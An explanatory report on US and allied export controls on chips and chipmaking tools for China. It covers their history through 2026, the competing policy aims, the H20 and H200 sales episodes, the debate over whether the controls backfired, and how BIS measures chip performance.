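# Chip export controls on China: whether they target frontier AI or the whole chip industry, and what difference the breadth makes

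## Background: chips, the machines that make them, and the controls since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the tools used to make them. Japan and the Netherlands, home to the most important toolmakers outside the United States, added their own controls in 2023. Trade in older chips and the tools for making them has stayed mostly open. Much of the concern in Washington is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models, which take very large numbers of advanced chips to train. Some analysts argue that the controls also pushed Chinese money and buyers towards older chips and domestic tools, and so strengthened China's chip industry as a whole. Others reply that Beijing had planned and paid for this growth long before, and that the controls failed only where they were too narrow.

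### Nodes and kinds of chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying transistors, the electronic switches that do a computer's work. Chipmakers improve their processors mainly by shrinking the transistors and packing in more of them. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing process a node and names it by a length in nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). The length once matched a real feature on the chip, but "4 nm" is now just a label for a process denser than "7 nm". Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice*, a study of Chinese chipmakers with data up to March 2023, compares the Apple processor in the iPhone 4, which had 149 million transistors on a 45 nm node, with the one in the iPhone 14 Pro, which has 16 billion on a 4 nm node.

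US rules count logic chips, which perform computation, as advanced at roughly 16/14 nm and below. The industry usually calls 28 nm and older nodes "mature" or "legacy", so nodes around 20 nm fall into neither category.

Smaller transistors help some chips far more than others. They greatly improve processors for phones, laptops and servers, as well as AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Microcontrollers, which are tiny computers on a single chip, gain much less. They do jobs such as reading a temperature sensor or running a washing machine's motor, at speeds in megahertz rather than the gigahertz of a phone processor, and most are made at nodes between 20 and 180 nm. Power chips switch large currents, for instance between a car's battery and its motor, and their transistors cannot be tiny because they have to withstand high voltages. Analogue chips turn sound, heat or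 radio waves into electrical signals, which depends more on precision and low noise than on transistor density. Memory makers measure progress by the number of cell layers they can stack in flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, and by the spacing of the lines in DRAM, a computer's working memory.

The label "mature" can therefore mislead, because a 90 nm or 45 nm process may be the state of the art in its own market, as Rhodium Group points out.

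Cars show why so many products stay on these nodes. A modern car contains hundreds of chips, and an electric one carries more than $1,000 worth of them, against about $330 for a conventional car. Carmakers want defect rates of around ten parts per billion. Because a car lasts about fifteen years, they also want suppliers that will keep delivering the same part for years, and they put new suppliers through long qualification before buying anything. A denser chip would add cost and risk to a seat motor without improving it. Appliance makers also stay with older chips, mostly because of price. Weapons makers have reasons similar to those of carmakers, since a missile or a radar stays in service for decades and its electronics have to survive heat, shock and sometimes radiation. Most of the chips inside a weapon are old designs, even when engineers used a very modern computer to design the weapon.

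AI training is different because of its scale. It takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which engineers split among thousands of accelerators working in step. A denser node fits more arithmetic units on each chip and uses less energy for each operation. Training on older chips is possible, but it takes many more of them, with a larger electricity bill and more time lost in passing data between chips. Each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside it, to supply data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. A country without advanced nodes or HBM can still train and run AI models, but it pays more for each unit of computing, and at frontier scale the extra cost may be prohibitive.

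### From design software to data centre

A chip starts as a design, drawn up with specialised software. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the market for this software together with Siemens EDA, a largely US-based unit of the German company Siemens. Many chip companies design chips but own no factories, including Nvidia and AMD in the United States and HiSilicon, the chip arm of the Chinese telecoms and electronics company Huawei.

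The factory, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers by repeating a short cycle many times. A deposition tool lays down a film of material. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching tool cuts the pattern into the film. Other machines heat the wafer, alter the silicon's electrical properties, clean it and inspect it for flaws. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of these steps.

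Lithography equipment is the hardest to replace. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines serve both mature nodes and much of the advanced range. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer patterns. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells them, and it has never delivered one to China. A handful of companies lead the other steps. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a November 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, names the six largest toolmakers by revenue: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML, and Tokyo Electron and Advantest of Japan. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC supplied 3.2% of the world's equipment by value in 2023 and 9.6% of what factories in China bought, though another estimate puts the Chinese share of the home market at 15%. The big foreign firms also train customers' staff, repair equipment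 and help with faults, so a ban on service can hurt a factory that already owns its tools.

Foundries make chips that other companies design. Taiwan's TSMC leads by a wide margin at the advanced nodes, followed by Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. In China, SMIC is the most advanced foundry for logic chips, and Hua Hong concentrates on mature nodes. Firms that both design and make their own chips, such as Texas Instruments, account for nearly all the mature-node capacity in the United States. American designers without a factory depend on Asian foundries for older chips as well as new ones. By Rhodium Group's count, China had 27% of the world's capacity at 20 to 45 nm and around 30% at 50 to 180 nm in March 2023. Memory is a separate business, led by Samsung, SK Hynix (also South Korean) and the American firm Micron. Their main Chinese challengers are YMTC in flash memory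 and CXMT in DRAM.

After a fab finishes a wafer, a packaging plant cuts it into chips, mounts them and adds their external electrical connections. Ordinary packaging is a large, competitive industry whose biggest firms include ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China. AI accelerators need more demanding packaging, which joins the processor and the HBM on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC does most of this work.

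The finished accelerators go into data centres by the thousand. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run many of the largest, and Alibaba and Tencent are among the big Chinese operators. A data centre's owner can rent computing power to customers on another continent, so a Chinese company can use an Nvidia chip that never enters China.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods, buyers and uses require an export licence. For the most sensitive sales to China, it has usually applied a presumption of denial, which in practice means it rejects the application.

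The central text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It required a licence to sell anyone in China certain high-performance chips, computers containing them, and certain chipmaking machines. Sellers also need a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even a spare part, if they know it will be used to make chips at a Chinese factory whose products pass stated technical limits. A seller may therefore be able to ship an etching tool without a licence to a fab that makes only 28 nm chips, but need one to ship the same tool to a fab whose chips pass those limits. This second control depends heavily on what the seller knows, and the Bureau told exporters to evaluate "all other available information" about their customers and not to rely on a signed statement alone.

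Two other provisions extend the controls beyond American goods. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over goods made abroad with US technology. Nearly every advanced foundry uses American tools and software, so TSMC has to refuse a Chinese order for a chip above the limits, just as an American factory would. The second provision requires "US persons", including American companies and individual citizens, to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips, even if they only service a machine with no American content.

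From the start, the controls have covered more than frontier AI but less than the whole chip industry. The performance limits for chips were high enough in 2022 to spare phone processors and the computers in self-driving cars, as Rhodium Group showed for several Chinese models. The restrictions on tools affect all of China's advanced logic production, because a factory that can make 14 nm chips for laptops can also make them for AI accelerators. BIS also included memory factories in the October 2022 rule, although memory was by then largely a commodity. That hit YMTC, which by some estimates had reached almost 5% of world flash-memory sales.

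### The sequence of controls

Washington had used chip controls against single Chinese companies before it turned to whole technologies. In April 2018 it cut off sales of US-designed chips to ZTE, a telecoms firm. The main rounds since then are these:

- On 16 May 2019 BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, its list of companies that need a licence to receive specified goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gives alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran as the ground. In 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to cover Huawei's orders abroad, which ended its chip production at TSMC.
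- On 18 December 2020, a date that the law firm Hogan Lovells confirms, BIS listed SMIC. The U.S. Department of Commerce set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. Other goods went to case-by-case review. The Dutch government had already blocked an EUV machine for SMIC in 2019, at American urging.
- On 7 October 2022 the first parts of the rule on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools took effect. Others followed on 12 and 21 October.
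- In 2023 the main allied toolmaking countries followed. They had reached an understanding with Washington early in the year on tools for logic chips at 14 nm and below. Japan's measures took effect on 23 July and the Dutch ones on 1 September.
- On 17 October 2023 BIS issued a revision, published on 25 October and in force from 17 November. It caught accelerators that Nvidia had designed for China to stay just under the 2022 limits, and it added more tools and more countries.
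- On 2 December 2024 BIS brought HBM under control, along with two dozen further types of chipmaking tool, and added 140 names to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers.
- On 15 January 2025 BIS published the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The new administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.
- In April 2025 the government in effect banned the H20, another Nvidia chip built to meet the rules, and then reversed course. By August it had agreed to license the chip in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200, and in January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.
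- On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on publication three days later.

The reopening did not restore trade to its earlier level. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese government was urging companies to avoid American accelerators "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning to cap imports. From then on, both American and Chinese restrictions determined how many Nvidia chips reached China.

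The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts rented computing. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Systems that recommend products to shoppers or posts to social media users are exempt. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Buyers with an American parent company can avoid this requirement by reporting. The rule also formally repealed the AI diffusion rule, which BIS had dropped eighteen months earlier. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim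 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS has kept expanding the controls since 2022, though "in fits and starts". The Chinese government condemned the new rule within days, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026).

### The backfire argument

Almost every round of controls on this list concerns advanced chips or the means of making them. *US sanctions transform China into legacy chip production juggernaut*, a 2024 news report in Tom's Hardware, gives the simplest version of the argument that the controls backfired. It says that Washington deliberately left chips at 28 nm and older out of its restrictions, and that China's output of such chips grew by 40% in the first quarter of 2024. On this view, the controls closed off the market for advanced chips, and Chinese investment went into the older chips that were still unrestricted.

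Critics also argue that the controls helped Chinese suppliers by changing what Chinese companies buy. CSIS notes in its 2026 study that the Chinese government had pressed companies for decades to use Chinese chips, and that they had mostly resisted because foreign chips were better. The controls gave them a reason to switch, since a company that relied on American chips or tools might suddenly lose its supply. Their demand then gave Chinese suppliers revenue and factory experience that subsidies alone had not provided. Chinese-made tools had about 10 to 15% of the Chinese market before the controls tightened, and 35% in 2025. Critics make a similar case about AI chips. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that studies technology policy, argued that the effective ban on Nvidia's H20 chip would cost the company sales and speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Nvidia had by then reported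 a loss of $5.5 billion.

Nobody disputes that growth followed the controls, but it is much harder to tell whether the controls caused it. The earlier CSIS paper, on toolmakers, points out that a Chinese government roadmap of September 2015 already set dated targets for replacing foreign tools, and that state money was flowing well before 2022. It also points to solar cells and electric cars, where Chinese firms rose just as fast without export controls. So a rise in Chinese output after October 2022 proves little by itself, and the controls' effect has to be judged by how far output departs from the path China was already on.

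A case in the same paper shows how hard the separation can be. In 2019 YMTC assigned more than 800 people, from its own staff and its suppliers, to removing American technology from its production, although no significant US control applied to the company at the time. This counts against the idea that the 2022 rules started the drive for self-sufficiency. It also suggests that fear of controls can change what a company buys before any control applies to it, since YMTC had just seen what happened to ZTE.

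The other question is whether a different regime would have done better, and the backfire argument supports two conflicting answers. If Chinese money moved into mature chips because US controls didn't cover them, the remedy would seem to be extending controls to those chips or the tools that make them. If Chinese buyers turned to domestic suppliers because they feared being cut off, broader controls would increase that fear, and a narrower regime with limits that buyers trusted not to change might have kept them buying from foreign suppliers. Critics often make both claims together, and each may be true of different firms and products.

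## Stating what the controls are meant to achieve

Whether the controls have worked depends on their aim, and American officials have stated several since 2022. Some wanted to keep computing power from the Chinese military. Others wanted the longest possible lead over China, or wanted Chinese programmers to keep using American chips. The same sales figure can indicate progress toward one of these aims and a setback for another.

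### Denial and the lead

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave mainly military reasons in the preamble to its October 2022 rule. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and logistics, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also objected to AI surveillance of Chinese citizens. It said it intended to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips or develop AI "for uses that are contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

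The stated objection is to certain uses, yet the licence requirement applies to every buyer in China, including a company that wants to improve a shopping app. BIS explained the difference by pointing to military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian and military industry, which makes it hard for a seller to know where a product will end up. Frontier AI became prominent as a concern in its own right later; BIS issued the rule almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Whether the aim is to limit weapons work or frontier AI affects how to judge the results, because a weapons laboratory needs far fewer chips than a company training a frontier model. Controls could leave China short of computing power overall while its weapons designers still have all they need.

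Three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, set a more ambitious aim. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he argued that the "sliding scale" policy of trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough. He wanted the United States to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The law firm Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) treats the speech as a preview of the October rules.

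A lead is relative, so the United States can also widen it by moving faster itself. Much of Sullivan's speech was about ways to do that, such as the CHIPS Act, which provides $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research. An official who wants a lead "as large as possible" also still has a reason to tighten the controls no matter how far behind Chinese factories fall.

Sullivan also praised the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced the country to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He took this as proof that export controls could hurt an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces. The example fits poorly with the rule that followed, because dishwashers run on mature chips and BIS did not restrict most trade in those.

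Both aims were still current in December 2026, when the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggled chips. In his opening statement, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, described AI as a race that one country would win. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said in hers that she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Both wanted stricter enforcement, though Scott was talking about a lead and Warren about denial.

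### Substitutes, revenue and dependence

A ban on selling chips achieves little if China can make equivalent ones, so BIS aimed at production too. In the rule's preamble, it called the ability to produce such chips "indigenously within China" contrary to American interests. According to the law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS announced that the rule was meant to restrict China's "ability to both purchase and manufacture" certain high-end chips with military applications. This aim, too, concerned advanced chips, and BIS did not set out to stop China from becoming self-sufficient at 28 nm or 90 nm.

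Concern for suppliers' revenue comes mostly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which BIS works. In it, Congress told the government to weigh how controls affect the American economy and American companies' ability to compete, reasoning that technological leadership depends on both. The October rule included some concessions to suppliers. BIS gave companies a temporary licence to keep making certain items in China for customers elsewhere, and promised case-by-case review for tools going to Chinese factories owned by American or allied companies. Leaving most trade in mature technology open helped suppliers far more, since Chinese factories could keep paying foreign toolmakers, which spend part of the money on research. Revenue matters here because it helps maintain the technological lead, so a company that defends its China sales on these grounds should be able to show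 that losing them would reduce its research.

The newest aim is to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a CNBC interview in July 2025 that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology. The argument rests on software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a company that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to adapt and retest its code. As long as it can buy Nvidia chips, it has little reason to switch. Huawei then has fewer users to find faults in its software and fewer outside programmers to extend it.

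Huang made a version of this case to two House committees on 1 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He argued that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and set standards, and that the United States would repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had taken the opposite position in July: "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia would sell the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use them.

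Each aim needs its own measure, and for most of them the obvious figure is the wrong one.

| Aim | What would show success | A figure that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deny computing power for military and frontier AI uses | Chinese military bodies and AI companies have less computing power, counting rented and smuggled chips, than they would have had without controls | Nvidia's reported sales to China, which leave out smuggling, rental and Chinese chips |
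| Keep as large a lead as possible | The gap in years between the best American or allied chips and AI models and the best Chinese ones grows | Chinese progress alone, which shows nothing about the gap |
| Stop China from making substitutes | Chinese factories make few advanced chips, with high costs and many defects | One impressive new Chinese chip, which may exist only in small numbers |
| Preserve suppliers' revenue | American and allied suppliers sell as much and spend as much on research as they would have done without controls | Record revenue during a worldwide boom |
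| Keep Chinese developers dependent | Chinese companies do most new AI work on American chips, and few programmers write for Huawei's | The number of export licences, since a licensed chip may never reach a buyer |

Some officials and analysts would add the security of America's own supply of mature chips, which the official statements of 2022 hardly touch.

### The H20: ban and reversal

The aims of denial and dependence conflicted openly over the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China. It is slow at arithmetic for a chip of its generation but has plenty of fast memory, which makes it good at inference (running trained models).

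On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a reason taken from the 2022 rule. BIS granted no licences at first, so the requirement worked as a ban. In July the administration changed its mind, during trade talks in which it wanted China to release rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. It promised Nvidia licences, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China.

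China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia at the end of July to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any hidden means of remote access, but officials later discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, and sales stayed small.

### The H200: terms of sale

The H200 has roughly six times the H20's processing power, and companies use it for training as well as inference. After a summit in South Korea in October 2025, President Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States.

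Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a BIS press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is close to the dependence argument. The payment to the Treasury fits none of the aims in the table, and it gives the government a financial interest in sales that its rules are meant to limit.

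BIS put the policy into force on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) offers case-by-case review for chips below two limits, one on processing performance and one on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both fall under them. An exporter has to meet these conditions, among others:

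- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will neither delay an American customer's order nor take up foundry capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau stay at or below half of what American customers have received for use at home.
- The buyer screens its own customers, so that no barred organisation can rent the chips, and the exporter lists remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
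- An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment in the United States.

Military users remain excluded. Chinese companies' data centres in other countries are generally excluded too, because BIS kept the presumption of denial for them. Because of the testing condition, chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for China travel through the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff on entry, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

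BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This is a much weaker aim than Sullivan's, which was the largest possible lead, because any American lead would satisfy it, however small. It is closer to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. A critic who faults the January rule for failing to maximise the lead is objecting to a change of aim.

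### Beijing holds back the H200

The Chinese government then did much of the restricting itself. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was describing China as "rejecting" the H200 when BIS released its rule. The US government later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in mid-July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026).

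That month Beijing relaxed its position a little. Companies could apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000. The United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland so Chinese chipmakers could grow, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

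By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Servers holding that many chips would cost more than $20 billion, even at the previous year's prices on the unofficial market. Nvidia reported licensed sales to China of $2.4 billion for the quarter ending 25 October and less than 1% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter before.

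On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the same quarter.

Such low sales suit the aim of denial, though Beijing caused much of the shortfall, and they are a poor result for the aim of dependence. Chinese officials wanted companies to use the H200 for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and Chinese processors for inference. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while it stayed committed to self-sufficiency. If the plan works, China gets American chips where it needs them most and keeps a large market for its own chipmakers. *H200 AI GPUs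 finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) concludes that the chips arrived too late for Nvidia, because Chinese suppliers had already taken over the market.

Chinese buyers still want Nvidia chips, however. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. If Nvidia delivers those cards and Beijing lets them in, many Chinese developers will keep writing software for CUDA. Selling chips that need no special deal may then serve the aim of dependence better than selling the H200.

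### Where the aims conflict

The case for selling depends on American chips replacing Chinese ones. That may happen when buyers can get as many chips as they want, but in a shortage they'll take both, and each import adds to China's computing power. There are signs of a shortage. AsiaOne cites a person familiar with the market who put the price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China at more than 6 million yuan in October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing's import limits help keep that price high, so it is a poor guide to how many chips Huawei could supply. But if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, H200 sales won't reduce its revenue for now. The dependence argument then rests on slower effects, such as which software programmers learn and whether investors still expect Huawei to have a market in five years.

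Denying China computing power and keeping it dependent on American chips also require different sales volumes. A few tens of thousands of H200s will not keep a country's developers on Nvidia's platform, but selling enough chips to crowd out Huawei would undo much of the effect of denying them. The January rule's cap of half the American volume is a compromise, and BIS did not explain why half would be low enough to protect the American lead or high enough to preserve China's dependence.

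Controls on chipmaking tools involve the same choice over a longer period. If Washington bars a Chinese factory from buying an American etching machine, the factory makes fewer advanced chips or makes them at greater cost, which serves the aim of stopping substitutes. But the American toolmaker loses the sale, and a Chinese toolmaker such as Naura gains a customer that can't buy elsewhere. The United States therefore benefits early, while the harm comes later. Someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive can reasonably accept a stronger Naura in the 2030s, but someone who expects a contest lasting decades may not. Much of the disagreement over whether tool controls "work" is about which period matters more.

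With this many aims, an administration can nearly always point to one that is going well. It could cite low H200 sales to China as evidence that the controls are denying China advanced chips, or high sales as evidence that they are keeping China dependent on American ones. To test the controls fairly, an evaluator has to choose the aim and the date of judgement before looking at the figures.

### Mature chips and foresight

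Leaving mature chips alone was a deliberate choice. BIS's stated reasons for the 2022 controls focused on advanced chips, as they had for SMIC in 2020, though it acknowledged that chipmaking tools also serve communications, health care and transport. In a speech at the Brookings Institution, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) described the controls as tailored to a narrow slice of technology and rejected China's charge of a technology blockade.

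Critics who say that the controls "inadvertently" strengthened China's mature-chip industry are making two claims. The first is that the controls caused some of the industry's growth, which can be checked against production and investment figures. The second is that officials did not foresee this. The official statements that the controls were not meant to restrict mature chips don't settle the second claim, because officials could have had that aim and still expected Chinese money to move into mature chips once the rule was in force.

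US officials certainly expected China to spend heavily on technology. In September 2022 Sullivan described a competitor "willing to devote nearly limitless resources" to overtaking the United States in technology, and China's targets for replacing foreign tools had been public for seven years. An official who knew this could easily have guessed that some of the money would go into whatever the controls left open, and could have accepted that as a tolerable drawback. It might even have looked like a benefit, because money and engineers that go into a 28 nm factory are not available for an advanced one. Under the aims that BIS stated in 2022, growth in China's production of mature chips is a failure only if it helps China make advanced chips or arm its forces. If the aims also include securing America's supply of older chips, that growth is a failure in itself.

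The way BIS made the rule lends some support to the critics. Citing urgency, BIS put the controls into effect without first seeking public comment, so toolmakers and chip buyers had no formal chance to warn about side effects beforehand. It took comments until 12 December 2022, two months after the first parts were in force. BIS did ask whether a broader or different scope was warranted for the advanced chips, so it knew that the boundary was open to argument.

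Whether any boost to China's mature-chip industry was inadvertent also depends on the round of controls. Officials may have overlooked this effect in October 2022, but they could hardly have been surprised by it in December 2024, after the press had reported rapid growth in China's output of mature chips. That month, BIS tightened the controls on advanced production and still left most mature-chip trade open. If those later controls added to the industry's growth, the effect was not inadvertent.

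## Drawing the line between frontier AI chips and the rest

BIS can restrict sales by item, by buyer or by use. Most of its rules on China combine these criteria, so a rule can be narrow in one respect and broad in another.

### Items, buyers and uses

An item control applies to any product with the technical features listed in the rule. The October 2022 limits on AI chips applied to all of China, so a chip that exceeded them needed a licence whether the customer was a weapons institute or a hospital. Exporters find such a rule fairly easy to follow, because they can usually tell from a chip's data sheet and destination whether it needs a licence. But designers can also use the published limits to build a chip that stays just below them.

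A buyer control applies to named companies, as the Entity List does. It leaves their competitors free to buy, but a single listing can cover almost every American product. Its weakness is that a listed company can order through a subsidiary or a front company.

A use control depends on what the customer will do with the goods. For example, an etching tool may go to a 28 nm fab but not to an advanced one. This kind of control comes closest to addressing what the government worries about, but it is also the hardest for sellers to follow, because they have to find out what happens inside the customer's factory.

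"Narrower" controls could mean fewer products, fewer customers or fewer forbidden uses, and each would affect different Chinese firms. The 2022 chip limits covered few products but applied to every customer in China, while the measures against Huawei covered a very wide range of goods for one group of companies.

Export controls can also discourage lawful sales. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised the chip limits in October 2023, it responded to a commenter who had warned that companies unable to understand the first version would "over-comply" and refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS disputed that only a few experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the formula for chips and added a list of warning signs for exporters. Over-compliance matters for the argument that the controls backfire, because a Chinese appliance maker that loses a supplier this way has the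 same reason to look for a domestic replacement as a company the rule covers.

### How BIS scores a chip

BIS measures AI chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The calculation takes the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the bit length of the numbers in those operations:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The basic operation in AI work is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. BIS counts it as two operations, as industry data sheets do, and adds up the operations of all the processing units on the chip.

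The formula includes bit length because a chip can usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. If BIS counted only operations, the result would depend on which kind the maker chose to quote. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second and one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second both come to 4,800, the limit BIS set in 2022. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest. It counts the theoretical maximum speed for "dense" calculations and ignores the higher "sparse" speed that many data sheets advertise, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros.

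Rhodium Group calculated the TPP of two Chinese chips. UNISOC's T820, a phone chip, performs 8 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 8 × 8 = 64. Horizon Robotics' Journey 5, a chip for self-driving cars, performs 128 trillion, so its TPP is 128 × 8 = 1,024. The car chip's TPP is about a fifth of the limit, and the phone chip's is about a seventy-fifth.

Nvidia's chips come much closer. Its data sheet for the A100, released in 2020, lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 4,992. That is only 4% above the limit, which suggests that BIS chose the figure to cover the A100, then the standard chip for training large models. The data sheet for its successor, the H100, lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that is the sparse speed; the dense speed is half that, for a TPP of about 15,800. Published specifications for the H20 give 148 trillion, or a TPP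 of 2,368.

The T820 also shows that performance and node are separate tests. TSMC makes the chip on a 6 nm process, well inside the advanced range. A Chinese company could therefore have a phone chip made in Taiwan even though Chinese factories could not freely buy the tools to make chips at that node.

### Chips that stay just under the limit

In 2022 BIS controlled a chip only if it had a high TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS had a good technical reason to include this speed, since chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. But a designer could escape the rule by keeping a chip below either threshold.

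Nvidia lowered the link speed. The A800 had the A100's processing power but links of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and the H800 was an H100 with its links also reduced to 400. An H800 had more than three times the TPP limit, yet Nvidia could sell it to almost anyone in China without a licence. Slower links lengthen training because chips spend more time waiting for data from each other. Engineers can recover much of the lost time by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they calculate. BIS concluded in 2023 that chips outside its limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

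In the October 2023 rule, BIS replaced the link-speed condition with one based on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The area includes only silicon with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which factories use from about 16/14 nm downwards. The A100 has 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6, while the H100's is about 19. The H20 has as much silicon as the H100, but much of its computing capacity is disabled, so its density is only 2.9.

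With these two measures BIS set up a tiered system for China:

- A data-centre chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.
- A weaker data-centre chip falls into a second tier if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density between 3.2 and 5.92. The exporter may use a licence exception, but has to notify BIS first and wait up to 25 days for a decision.
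- A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres, such as a gaming card, is exempt below a TPP of 4,800. Above that, the exporter has to notify BIS.

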